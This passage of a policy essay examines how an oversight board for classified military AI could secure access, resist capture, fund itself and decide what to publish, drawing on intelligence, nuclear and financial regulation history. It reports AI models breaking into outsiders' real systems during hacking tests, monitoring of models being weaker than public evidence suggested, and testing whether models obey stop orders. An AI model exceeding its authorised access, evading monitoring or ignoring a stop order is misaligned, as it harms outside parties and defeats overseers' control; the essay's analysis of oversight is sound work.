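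It is also unclear whether courts can intervene when a clearance denial violates someone's constitutional rights, a question that FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes as a recurring source of confusion. In 2018 President Trump announced that he had revoked the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director who had criticised him. In 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A federal judge blocked that revocation in December, about nine months after the order, while Zaid's lawsuit was still at an early stage. A board member in the same position might be unable to read classified files for that long.

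### The ethics office that could not investigate

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Justice Department lawyers had approved the programme. Members of Congress asked the department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by its lawyers, to find out whether they had acted properly.

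The head of the office, Marshall Jarrett, began asking for clearances in January 2006. His staff had handled highly classified cases before, but this programme had its own access list. On 9 May he learned that the clearances had been denied, and he closed the inquiry. In July Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told a Senate committee that President Bush had made the decision himself. The administration said it wanted to limit the number of people who knew about the programme. Jarrett had already pointed out that a large team of lawyers and FBI agents had promptly received clearances to look for the source of the newspaper's story.

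The clearances came through in November 2007, days after Michael Mukasey became attorney general, and the office reopened its inquiry. It had lost eighteen months, although nobody had dismissed Jarrett or reduced his office's powers. The president who refused access had also authorised the programme under investigation. The same conflict of interest would arise whenever an AI board investigated a system the president had personally approved.

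### The CIA and the Senate committee's computers

The Senate intelligence committee ran into trouble after it had gained access. In 2009 it began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Under an arrangement with Leon Panetta, then the agency's director, committee staff read CIA documents in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on a network the agency ran, part of which was reserved for the committee. CIA contractors read every document before releasing it to the committee, and eventually released more than six million pages.

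In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already received were missing, about 870 in February and about 50 more in May. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed the contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised. Later that year the staff came across drafts of an internal review in which, Feinstein said, the CIA agreed with some of the committee's criticisms. When the CIA disputed the committee's findings in 2013, the staff took a printed copy of part of the review to their own secure office in the Senate.

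CIA officials suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, and searched the committee's part of the network. Brennan, then the director, told Feinstein about the search in January 2014, and she made the dispute public in a Senate speech in March. By then a CIA lawyer had asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and that the accusation against the staff had no factual basis. Brennan apologised, and the Justice Department prosecuted nobody. A panel that reviewed the matter for the CIA recommended no punishment, partly because the agency and the committee had never agreed on clear rules.

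The committee still published a long summary of its report that December. It could fight back because Feinstein was a senior senator, and the Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor. Appointed members of an AI board would not have this protection, so they would depend more on written rules about who controls the computers.

### Stronger rights in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

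British law requires everyone who works for the intelligence agencies to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner whatever documents and information the commissioner needs. The commissioner can also demand access to the agencies' technical systems. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a weaker right, because a minister can withhold sensitive material from it.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, has a legal right to see any information that a federal department holds, including confidential legal advice. This right overrides other statutes, and the main exception is for cabinet secrets. But in its early years the review agency complained of long delays at Canada's signals intelligence service, whose files it could not search directly. A legal right to information is less useful when the agency under review decides which documents fit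 the request and how soon to send them.

Dutch law requires the intelligence services to give their review committee direct access to their systems, so its investigators can run their own searches instead of asking the service to pick out documents. An AI board should have the same right. But a search finds only what the operator has recorded, so the board also has to run the model to learn what it would do in a new situation.

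### What access to an AI system involves

The board first needs the version of the model that officers use, with the same instructions and connected tools. The operator could supply a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them, so the board could confirm it had tested the right version. Testers also need to examine the model's internal workings and switch off its safeguards, since an enemy or a careless officer might disable them.

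Training records can reveal where a fault came from, and incident records can reveal faults that tests missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

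Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might involve internet access. It found nothing else as serious. Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 85 working years. A board will therefore need AI to read an operator's records, and should not rely only on the model it is investigating.

The board should be able to see unreleased test results, because an operator that runs ten tests can publish only the nine that went well. It should also be able to interview engineers without their managers present, because the engineers may know about a problem that nobody has written down.

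Independent testing takes a lot of computing power, so an operator could obstruct the board without refusing any request, by lending it too little. To be 95 per cent confident that a model ignores an order to stop less than once in 10,000 attempts, the board needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes two hours and the operator lends enough computing power for 100 copies of the model, the test takes 25 days. With enough for only 10 copies, it takes 250 days, by which time the operator may have replaced the model.

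### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with some passages removed, resembles a safety case for its models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) is low, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases the report considers.

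METR reviewed this argument using Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

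Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of the weaknesses, since later models might learn from them how to avoid monitoring. But the omission also made the monitoring look better than it was. Classified systems would have the same problem, because the faults an enemy could exploit are the ones an operator has the best reasons to keep secret. Outsiders should therefore expect the public evidence about such a system to be too favourable, even if everyone involved is honest.

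Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could not check it against the company's records. Other METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One result was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In October Anthropic also began giving six METR staff hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

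This is remarkable openness for a private company, but Anthropic still set the terms. Midway through the eleven weeks, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A board with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry that criticism would affect its access.

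Some legislators would keep government testing voluntary too. Under a June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), companies could agree to classified tests by a Commerce Department centre. The centre could publish information from a company only with that company's consent, and no government body could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. These terms might persuade companies to take part, but a board working under them could find a serious fault and be unable to act on it.

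### The security cost

Anyone who learns a secret might leak it, and overseers are unusually attractive targets for spies because they see many programmes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 secret AI programmes each employ 200 people who know only their own programme. A board with 5 members and 25 staff adds less than 1 per cent to the 4,000 people who already have access. But if all 30 can see all 20 programmes, and each is as likely to leak as anyone else, the expected number of programmes exposed rises by 15 per cent. If the members see every programme but each staff member sees only four, the increase is 5 per cent.

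The best-known American leakers of recent years, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, worked for the armed forces or an intelligence contractor. This is weak evidence that overseers are less likely to leak, since there are far fewer overseers. The Senate intelligence committee's security director, James Wolfe, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

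The most damaging leak would be of a model's weights, because a foreign government could then run the model itself. The board can avoid adding to that risk by never keeping its own copy. Its cleared technical staff could test the model in a secure room at the operator's site, where nobody may bring in a phone or take out a file. If they did most of this work, board members would need to see the raw material only to settle disputes.

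Logs of who opened which file deter leaks and help investigators trace them. But an operator who could read the logs would learn what the board was looking into, so a security officer employed by the board should keep them and release the relevant part only when there is evidence of a leak. The board should also control the computers that store its notes, even if they are in the operator's building.

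### Clauses for a statute

Congress could adapt the following text, which borrows from the foreign laws and from the 2019 amendment that restored the nuclear safety board's access:

1. Despite any other law, an operator shall give the board prompt and unfettered access to any information, system, facility or employee that the board considers relevant to its work.
2. Appointment to the board establishes a member's need to know about every classified frontier AI system, including systems in compartments and systems used in covert action.
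3. The executive branch shall decide each member's clearance within 60 days. An official who denies or suspends a clearance shall send written reasons to the member and the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, and three federal judges shall review the decision within 30 days.
4. An agency shall notify the board before it first uses a classified frontier AI system. Only the president may delay this notice, in writing, for up to 30 days at a time, and shall inform the leaders of both parties in Congress.
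5. An operator shall let the board test the version in service, with its tools and settings, and shall supply enough computing power for the board to finish on time.
6. No operator may enter, search or alter the board's workspace, or remove anything from it, without the board's written consent.
7. No agency may buy a frontier AI system unless the developer agrees to give the board its training records and unreleased test results, and not to punish employees who speak to the board.

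The second and third clauses are the most likely to fail in court, because a president could cite *Egan* and argue that the Constitution leaves these decisions to the executive. Congress should state that the other clauses remain in force if a court strikes those two down. It could also give operators who want to deploy quickly a reason to cooperate. If the law requires a short wait before deployment, the wait could begin only when the operator certifies to Congress that the board has received what it requested. Officials who knowingly signed a false certificate could face prosecution.

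### Signs that access is failing

| What the board should track | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Days taken to decide each clearance | Jarrett's office waited about four months for a refusal |
| Documents that disappear after delivery | The Senate committee lost about 920 in 2010 |
| Incidents the board finds before the operator reports them | A high number suggests that the operator's own searches miss things or that it is hiding them |
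| Tests left unfinished for lack of computing power | An operator can cause delay without refusing a request |
| Share of evidence that the board found for itself | A low share means that the operator is choosing what the board sees |
| Systems that the board first hears about from the press or a whistleblower | The list of systems is incomplete |

Cleared congressional committees could compare these figures from year to year without learning what any system does. They should also ask how many requests the board made, because a board that has stopped asking for difficult files will report no refusals.

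## Staffing, funding and the risk of capture

A board may stop asking for difficult files because they never held anything useful, or because its members have come to trust the operator too much. The second case is capture, but the board's request log would look the same in both. Captured overseers may also believe that they are doing their job well.

### How overseers come to favour the overseen

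Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a book on capture, regard bribery as the exception in the United States and unspoken bargains, many involving future jobs, as more typical. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, assumes that a good AI engineer can earn roughly $1 million a year, while the general federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. An engineer who leaves government and spends five years at a company therefore gains about $4 million. If going easy on that company raised the chance of an offer by only 5 percentage points, leniency would be worth $200,000 to the engineer, or a year's government pay, which could influence a decision without anyone proposing a deal.

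Operators can also influence a board through the information they give it. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist who contributed to the book, argues that regulators of complex industries need specialised information from the companies, so their decisions can appear to favour those companies even when they are trying to serve the public. He adds that such regulation may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. The risk is greater when an overseer needs a company's permission to examine its systems, because the overseer then has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In September, for example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

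Even an overseer with good information and no plans to change jobs may absorb the industry's way of thinking. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture, in which officials come to believe that they serve the public best by advancing the industry's agenda. The economist Luigi Zingales raises the same worry about academic experts, since a regulator that relies on them also takes on any bias they have picked up from industry. AI companies employ many of the leading specialists in their field. A board for military AI would also hear constantly from officers who think the greatest danger is falling behind a rival.

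Whoever controls a board's budget can punish it without disputing any of its findings. That could be a congressional committee that supports the programme under review, or the AI companies if their fees pay the board's staff.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted they would.

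*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in New Rambler Review, quotes a definition under which regulation is captured only if it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove capture, an investigator must state what the public interest requires in a form that evidence could refute. They must also show that decisions moved away from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused much of the shift.

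Suppose Congress requires a model to obey an order to stop in at least 9,999 of 10,000 attempts, and the board approves one that obeyed in 9,990. The approval reflects honest agreement with the operator if the board found that the test counted some harmless delays as failures, and would accept the same evidence from any operator. It looks like capture if the board relaxed the standard for one operator alone, after that operator lobbied for it. The statute provides a standard against which to compare the board's decision. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, that laws passed by Congress can serve as a measure of the public interest, which is another reason to give a secret board an exact mandate.

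The test works less well when board members merely share an operator's assumptions. Engstrom (2013) points out that capture through ideas begins to resemble the ordinary marketplace of ideas, in which some arguments win and others lose. The operator may never have tried to influence the board, so its members could fail the public without meeting the definition of capture.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than the alternative. Strong capture occurs when

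B − K − C < η

where B is the benefit of the regulation, K its cost, C the loss due to capture, and η the value that the regulation must reach to be worth having. Suppose a board prevents harm worth 100 a year and costs 30, and Congress could get a net benefit of 20 by other means. The board is worth keeping as long as capture costs less than 50. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but their cases come mostly from regulators that work in public. A captured secret board has an extra cost, because cleared members of Congress who rely on its approval may stop asking questions of their own.

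### Bank examiners, lawyers and central bankers

The cleanest evidence on lenient supervision comes from American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how state and federal supervisors treated the same state-chartered banks. The two take turns examining each bank on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient one. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. More banks failed where state supervisors were unusually lenient compared with federal ones.

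Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors seemed to be lenient with banks because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. Neither explanation involves anyone behaving badly, and the study found no sign that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. Supervisors of military AI might be lenient for a similar reason, because they care about the programme's success and know the consequences of a delay.

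Research on the revolving door, through which officials move to jobs in the industry they oversaw, has produced mixed results. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, although there were some signs of favour-seeking among those based in Washington. By contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted patents about 10 percentage points more often to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the resulting patents attracted fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

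These results are compatible if officials do whatever impresses a future employer. Law firms want lawyers who can win cases, and SEC lawyers can show in open court that they do. A firm that applies for patents benefits directly when an examiner is generous. Shive and Forster (2017) found that measures of financial firms' risk fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, which suggests that the firms wanted help managing risk. But this result is about the firm after the hire, so it is weaker evidence of how the regulator behaved before it.

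The staff of a board overseeing classified AI would have incentives closer to those at the patent office than to those at the SEC. Outsiders would give them little credit for strictness they couldn't see, while the operator would know exactly who had been lenient.

Legal independence does not stop board members' careers from influencing their decisions. *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (Adolph, 2013) compared the careers of central bankers in rich countries with their decisions. Those who had worked in private finance tended to favour higher interest rates and lower inflation than those who had risen through government, and Adolph found a similar pattern on the Fed's rate-setting committee. Former bankers may have learned to dislike inflation, or they may have hoped to return to banking. It is hard to tell which, but either way an AI board should not draw all its members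 from the same few companies or the same intelligence agency.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the army's wartime bomb programme. Five civilians, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran the laboratories, the weapons plants and nearly everything else to do with atomic energy, much of it in secret. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it.

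The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, was supposed to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secret work. Unlike most joint committees, it could also send bills directly to both houses. Its members came to know the subject well, but many were enthusiasts for atomic energy, and some had laboratories or weapons plants in their home states. In 1956 several members backed a bill to make the commission build power reactors faster than it wanted to. The Senate passed the bill, but the House rejected it.

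That same year, a group of companies sought permission to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, near Detroit. The commission's own panel of safety experts reported that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission withheld the report and issued a construction permit. Congress learned of the report when one commissioner, Thomas Murray, mentioned it in testimony. The commission then offered the Joint Committee a copy on condition that it stay confidential, and the chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, refused. In 1957 Congress wrote the safety panel into law and required publication of its reports on reactor licences. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

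The commission also withheld a high estimate of how many people a reactor accident could kill. In 1957 it published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the study for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965, and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission did not release the update until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for it.

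Some of the bias arose without pressure from anyone. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety official at the commission, suggested that it stop approving a common design for the structure that contains steam and radiation after an accident. Joseph Hendrie, another senior safety official, found the idea attractive but wrote that regulators and industry had accepted the design so widely that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". Although Hendrie was a regulator, his objection was one that a promoter of nuclear power would make. He later chaired the agency that took over the commission's safety work.

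Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, while research and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. The split did not immediately change attitudes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the new regulator, which had inherited its predecessor's safety staff, had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

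Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the Atomic Energy Commission is not a clear case of capture, because much of the pressure to build reactors came from Congress. Similarly, Christopher Carrigan finds in a chapter of the same book that industry did influence the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore oil regulator at the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, but that voters and legislators had also given it aims that were hard to reconcile. Congress can avoid this conflict by giving an AI board no duty to promote AI. The federal testing centre already has two such aims, innovation and standards, in its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

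The Joint Committee had full access to secrets but was not much of a check, so Congress should also be careful about who oversees the board. The Senate intelligence committee once limited its members to eight years, partly to keep them from growing too close to the agencies. It dropped the limit in 2004 after the September 11 commission argued that members needed longer to learn the subject. For AI, a compromise might be to replace a third of the members every few years.

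### Whether secrecy makes capture worse

The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission allows a rough comparison between oversight of open and secret programs. Civilian reactors, which the public knew a good deal about, got a separate regulator. The weapons plants stayed with an agency that judged its own safety until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board 14 years later. Secrecy may not explain the whole delay, since the plants were also doing urgent military work.

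Moss and Carpenter credit several ordinary defences with limiting capture, including courts, the press and public comment on proposed rules. A classified programme has little of any of these. Even the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret requests, normally hears only the government's side. In another chapter of the book, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer find that enforcement of US mine safety rules depends partly on how much public attention mine safety is getting, but faults in a classified model get no public attention.

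Secrecy protects an overseer from one kind of pressure, because companies without clearances cannot lobby against a decision they have not heard about. Supervision can also be weak without secrecy, as the lenient bank examiners show. Secrecy probably does more to prolong capture than to start it. At the Atomic Energy Commission, important corrections came after someone disclosed information the commission had withheld.

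### Hiring from a small profession

If an AI board matched company pay, 25 technical staff would cost about $25 million a year, or about $1 million each. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a $20 million House ceiling on the federal testing centre's funding, which would pay for 20 such people and nothing else. Congress rarely lets public employees earn $1 million a year, and a Fed governor makes less than a quarter of that.

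A public body can still hire good people for less. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Herbie Bradley, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, credits the institute's success to talent, early political support, freedom to operate and funding. CEPA adds that these hires helped build trust with the companies. Such trust is useful when companies control access, though it could also encourage the shared outlook that Kwak describes.

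A board could refuse anyone who had worked in the industry, but it would have few candidates left. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead the federal testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Owning shares in an AI company creates a more immediate conflict of interest than a past salary from one. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but shares in a private AI company can be hard to sell. Congress should require board members and technical staff to sell any such shares before they start, and let them postpone the tax on the sale, as it already does for many federal appointees.

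### A regulator that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed using industry money to solve the pay problem. AI companies would provide most of the funding for a standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' private regulator. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of selling in the United States. The body would eventually write its own unpublished tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

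Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Sources in the story, which Claims Journal carried, said the plan would give AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. According to Kahn, even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred this to direct government control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted stronger oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would let a federal agency block a model's release from the first day.

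The federal part of the plan soon stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create the body. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new regulation, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

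*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies now plan to launch the body, whose name is provisional, by early 2027 without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them. The names under discussion show how small the profession is. 李 lists two possible scientific advisers, though the organisers may not have approached either. Beth Barnes runs METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the federal testing centre.

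Critics point to FINRA's record. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year it had the power. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding misconduct because it advises lawyers in investor disputes, but it is still striking that FINRA restricted no firms.

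In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see a closer parallel in credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) likewise accepts self-regulation as one part of a public system. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn also quotes, wants a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory and independent audits of whether companies pass them.

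Thomas, who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, argues that the body's design would guard against capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors, as they do at FINRA (12 to 10). A levy on all computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, a federal supervisor could write one. Thomas also expects companies to want strict enforcement against their rivals.

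Thomas's proposal to spread the cost across all users of computing power is better than billing each laboratory. But Thomas would also require each independent governor to win a majority among the industry governors. With ten industry governors, five could block a candidate known for being tough. Companies may want scrutiny of their rivals, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can meet cheaply or that newcomers cannot meet. 李 reports fears that the new authority could shut out open-source developers.

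*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, would have the government examine companies itself from the start and bring in private verifiers only once the market for them could resist capture. In the last phase, each company would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Regulators would notice if the chosen verifiers kept giving better marks than the assigned ones, just as Agarwal and colleagues noticed the difference between state and federal bank examiners' ratings.

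The FINRA model has a more basic gap for classified systems, because its members would be companies and the Pentagon would not be one of them. Nguyen and colleagues add that FINRA has never produced a finding that was a national security secret, whereas an AI tester soon would. An industry body could still help by writing unclassified standards and paying salaries that Congress will not fund.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

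Anthropic has tried to create independent overseers inside a company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint some of the company's directors and advises its leaders on AI risk. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008 on its AI oversight trust* (2026). In July Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the 2008 financial crisis, joined three other trustees. One of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, wrote a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book.

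A government board should copy the trust's ban on owning shares, but the rest of the trust's design gives less protection than the Fed's. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, its trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The Next Web doubts that such structures constrain a company much. Bernanke's reputation would make ignoring him more embarrassing, but only if the public heard about the disagreement, and the public usually wouldn't hear about disagreements on a secret board.

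### Where the money could come from

Every source of money gives someone a means of pressure, as several American agencies have found.

| Source | Who can apply pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly vote in Congress | Any majority that dislikes the findings | Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding |
| Fees from the overseen | Large payers, especially if they can switch regulators | Washington Mutual provided 12 to 15 per cent of its regulator's revenue before it failed in 2008 |
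| Share of the Fed's income | The agency's own head, or Congress by changing the law | Acting heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked for nothing in 2018 and 2025 |
| Levy on computing power | Cloud companies that lobby to lower the rate | None yet |

The Washington Mutual case is the clearest warning about funding a regulator through fees from the firms it supervises. Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision found hundreds of problems at the bank over five years, but the office took little formal action. Savings banks could move to another regulator by changing their charter, and the office gained fees when other lenders switched to it. Congress later abolished the office. Fees are less dangerous when the payer can't choose another regulator, as with the owners of nuclear power stations, who pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget.

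The Fed covers its costs with interest on the bonds it owns, so it never has to ask Congress for money. An AI board has no such income. Congress could let the board draw on the Fed's income, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does under an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the bureau gets the money only if its head requests it, and a president can install a head who refuses to request it.

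Congress could fix an AI board's budget several years ahead and require the Treasury to pay it automatically. A levy of 0.5 per cent on $5 billion of classified AI contracts would raise $25 million, enough to pay the technical staff. But the board's budget should not depend on how much the levy raises, because the board would then lose money whenever it delayed a purchase.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

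The best evidence on capture concerns who chooses and pays the inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. An AI board could adopt all of these changes by assigning and paying outside testers itself and having a second team repeat some tests without knowing the first team's results.

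The bank study indirectly supports rotating staff, since regularly changing examiners exposed the lenient ones. Rotation every two or three years would also make it harder for an operator to befriend staff. But testers need time to learn a complex system, so the board should rotate them one at a time.

Some evidence suggests that cooling-off periods, which delay a former official's move to industry, change behaviour. One federal rule applies only to officials paid above a certain amount. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. In the agencies with the most regulatory power, about a third of regulators seemed to give up around 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay under it. The restriction clearly matters to them, but they can avoid it by accepting lower pay, so an AI board's rule should cover all technical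 staff whatever they earn. A two-year ban would put off some recruits. To compensate, the board could keep paying former staff their salaries during the ban. For 25 people earning $200,000 a year, this would cost at most $10 million if all of them left at once.

Moss and Carpenter's list of safeguards includes a "devil's advocate", someone whose job is to argue against the agency's conclusions. The evidence for this safeguard is weaker. In a laboratory experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), people came up with more original ideas when they faced a sincere dissenter than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since it failed to foresee the 1973 war, but Hamas still surprised it in October 2023.

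A paid critic on an AI board should be someone who really doubts the operator's claims and has enough computing power to test them. The critic also needs protection from the board. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an Atomic Energy Commission laboratory, began to argue that the commission's radiation limits were far too loose. Many specialists disputed their figures, but the laboratory responded by taking away most of Tamplin's staff. Congress could prevent a board from doing the same by setting the critic's budget in law and letting the critic write directly to its cleared members.

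## Deciding what to publish

A critic on the board's staff can write to cleared members of Congress, but everyone else will know only what the board publishes. Publication helps outsiders judge a board, but it can also make members more guarded with one another. The best evidence of how much more guarded they become comes from an accident at the Federal Reserve.

### The transcripts nobody expected

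From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings of the Fed's rate-setting committee to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Representative Henry Gonzalez, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts, and later the new ones, about five years after each meeting. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no outside readers with what they said afterwards.

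Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested a version of this fear in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. In their model, members who care about their careers may keep quiet in public because a mistaken dissent would make them look less expert. They examined a record of who voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals and found that members became less willing to dissent after 1993, both on the interest rate and on the likely direction of future policy.

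Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted disagreements among voting members in the same kind of data, leaving out 1993 itself.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with the chair | 48 | 27 |
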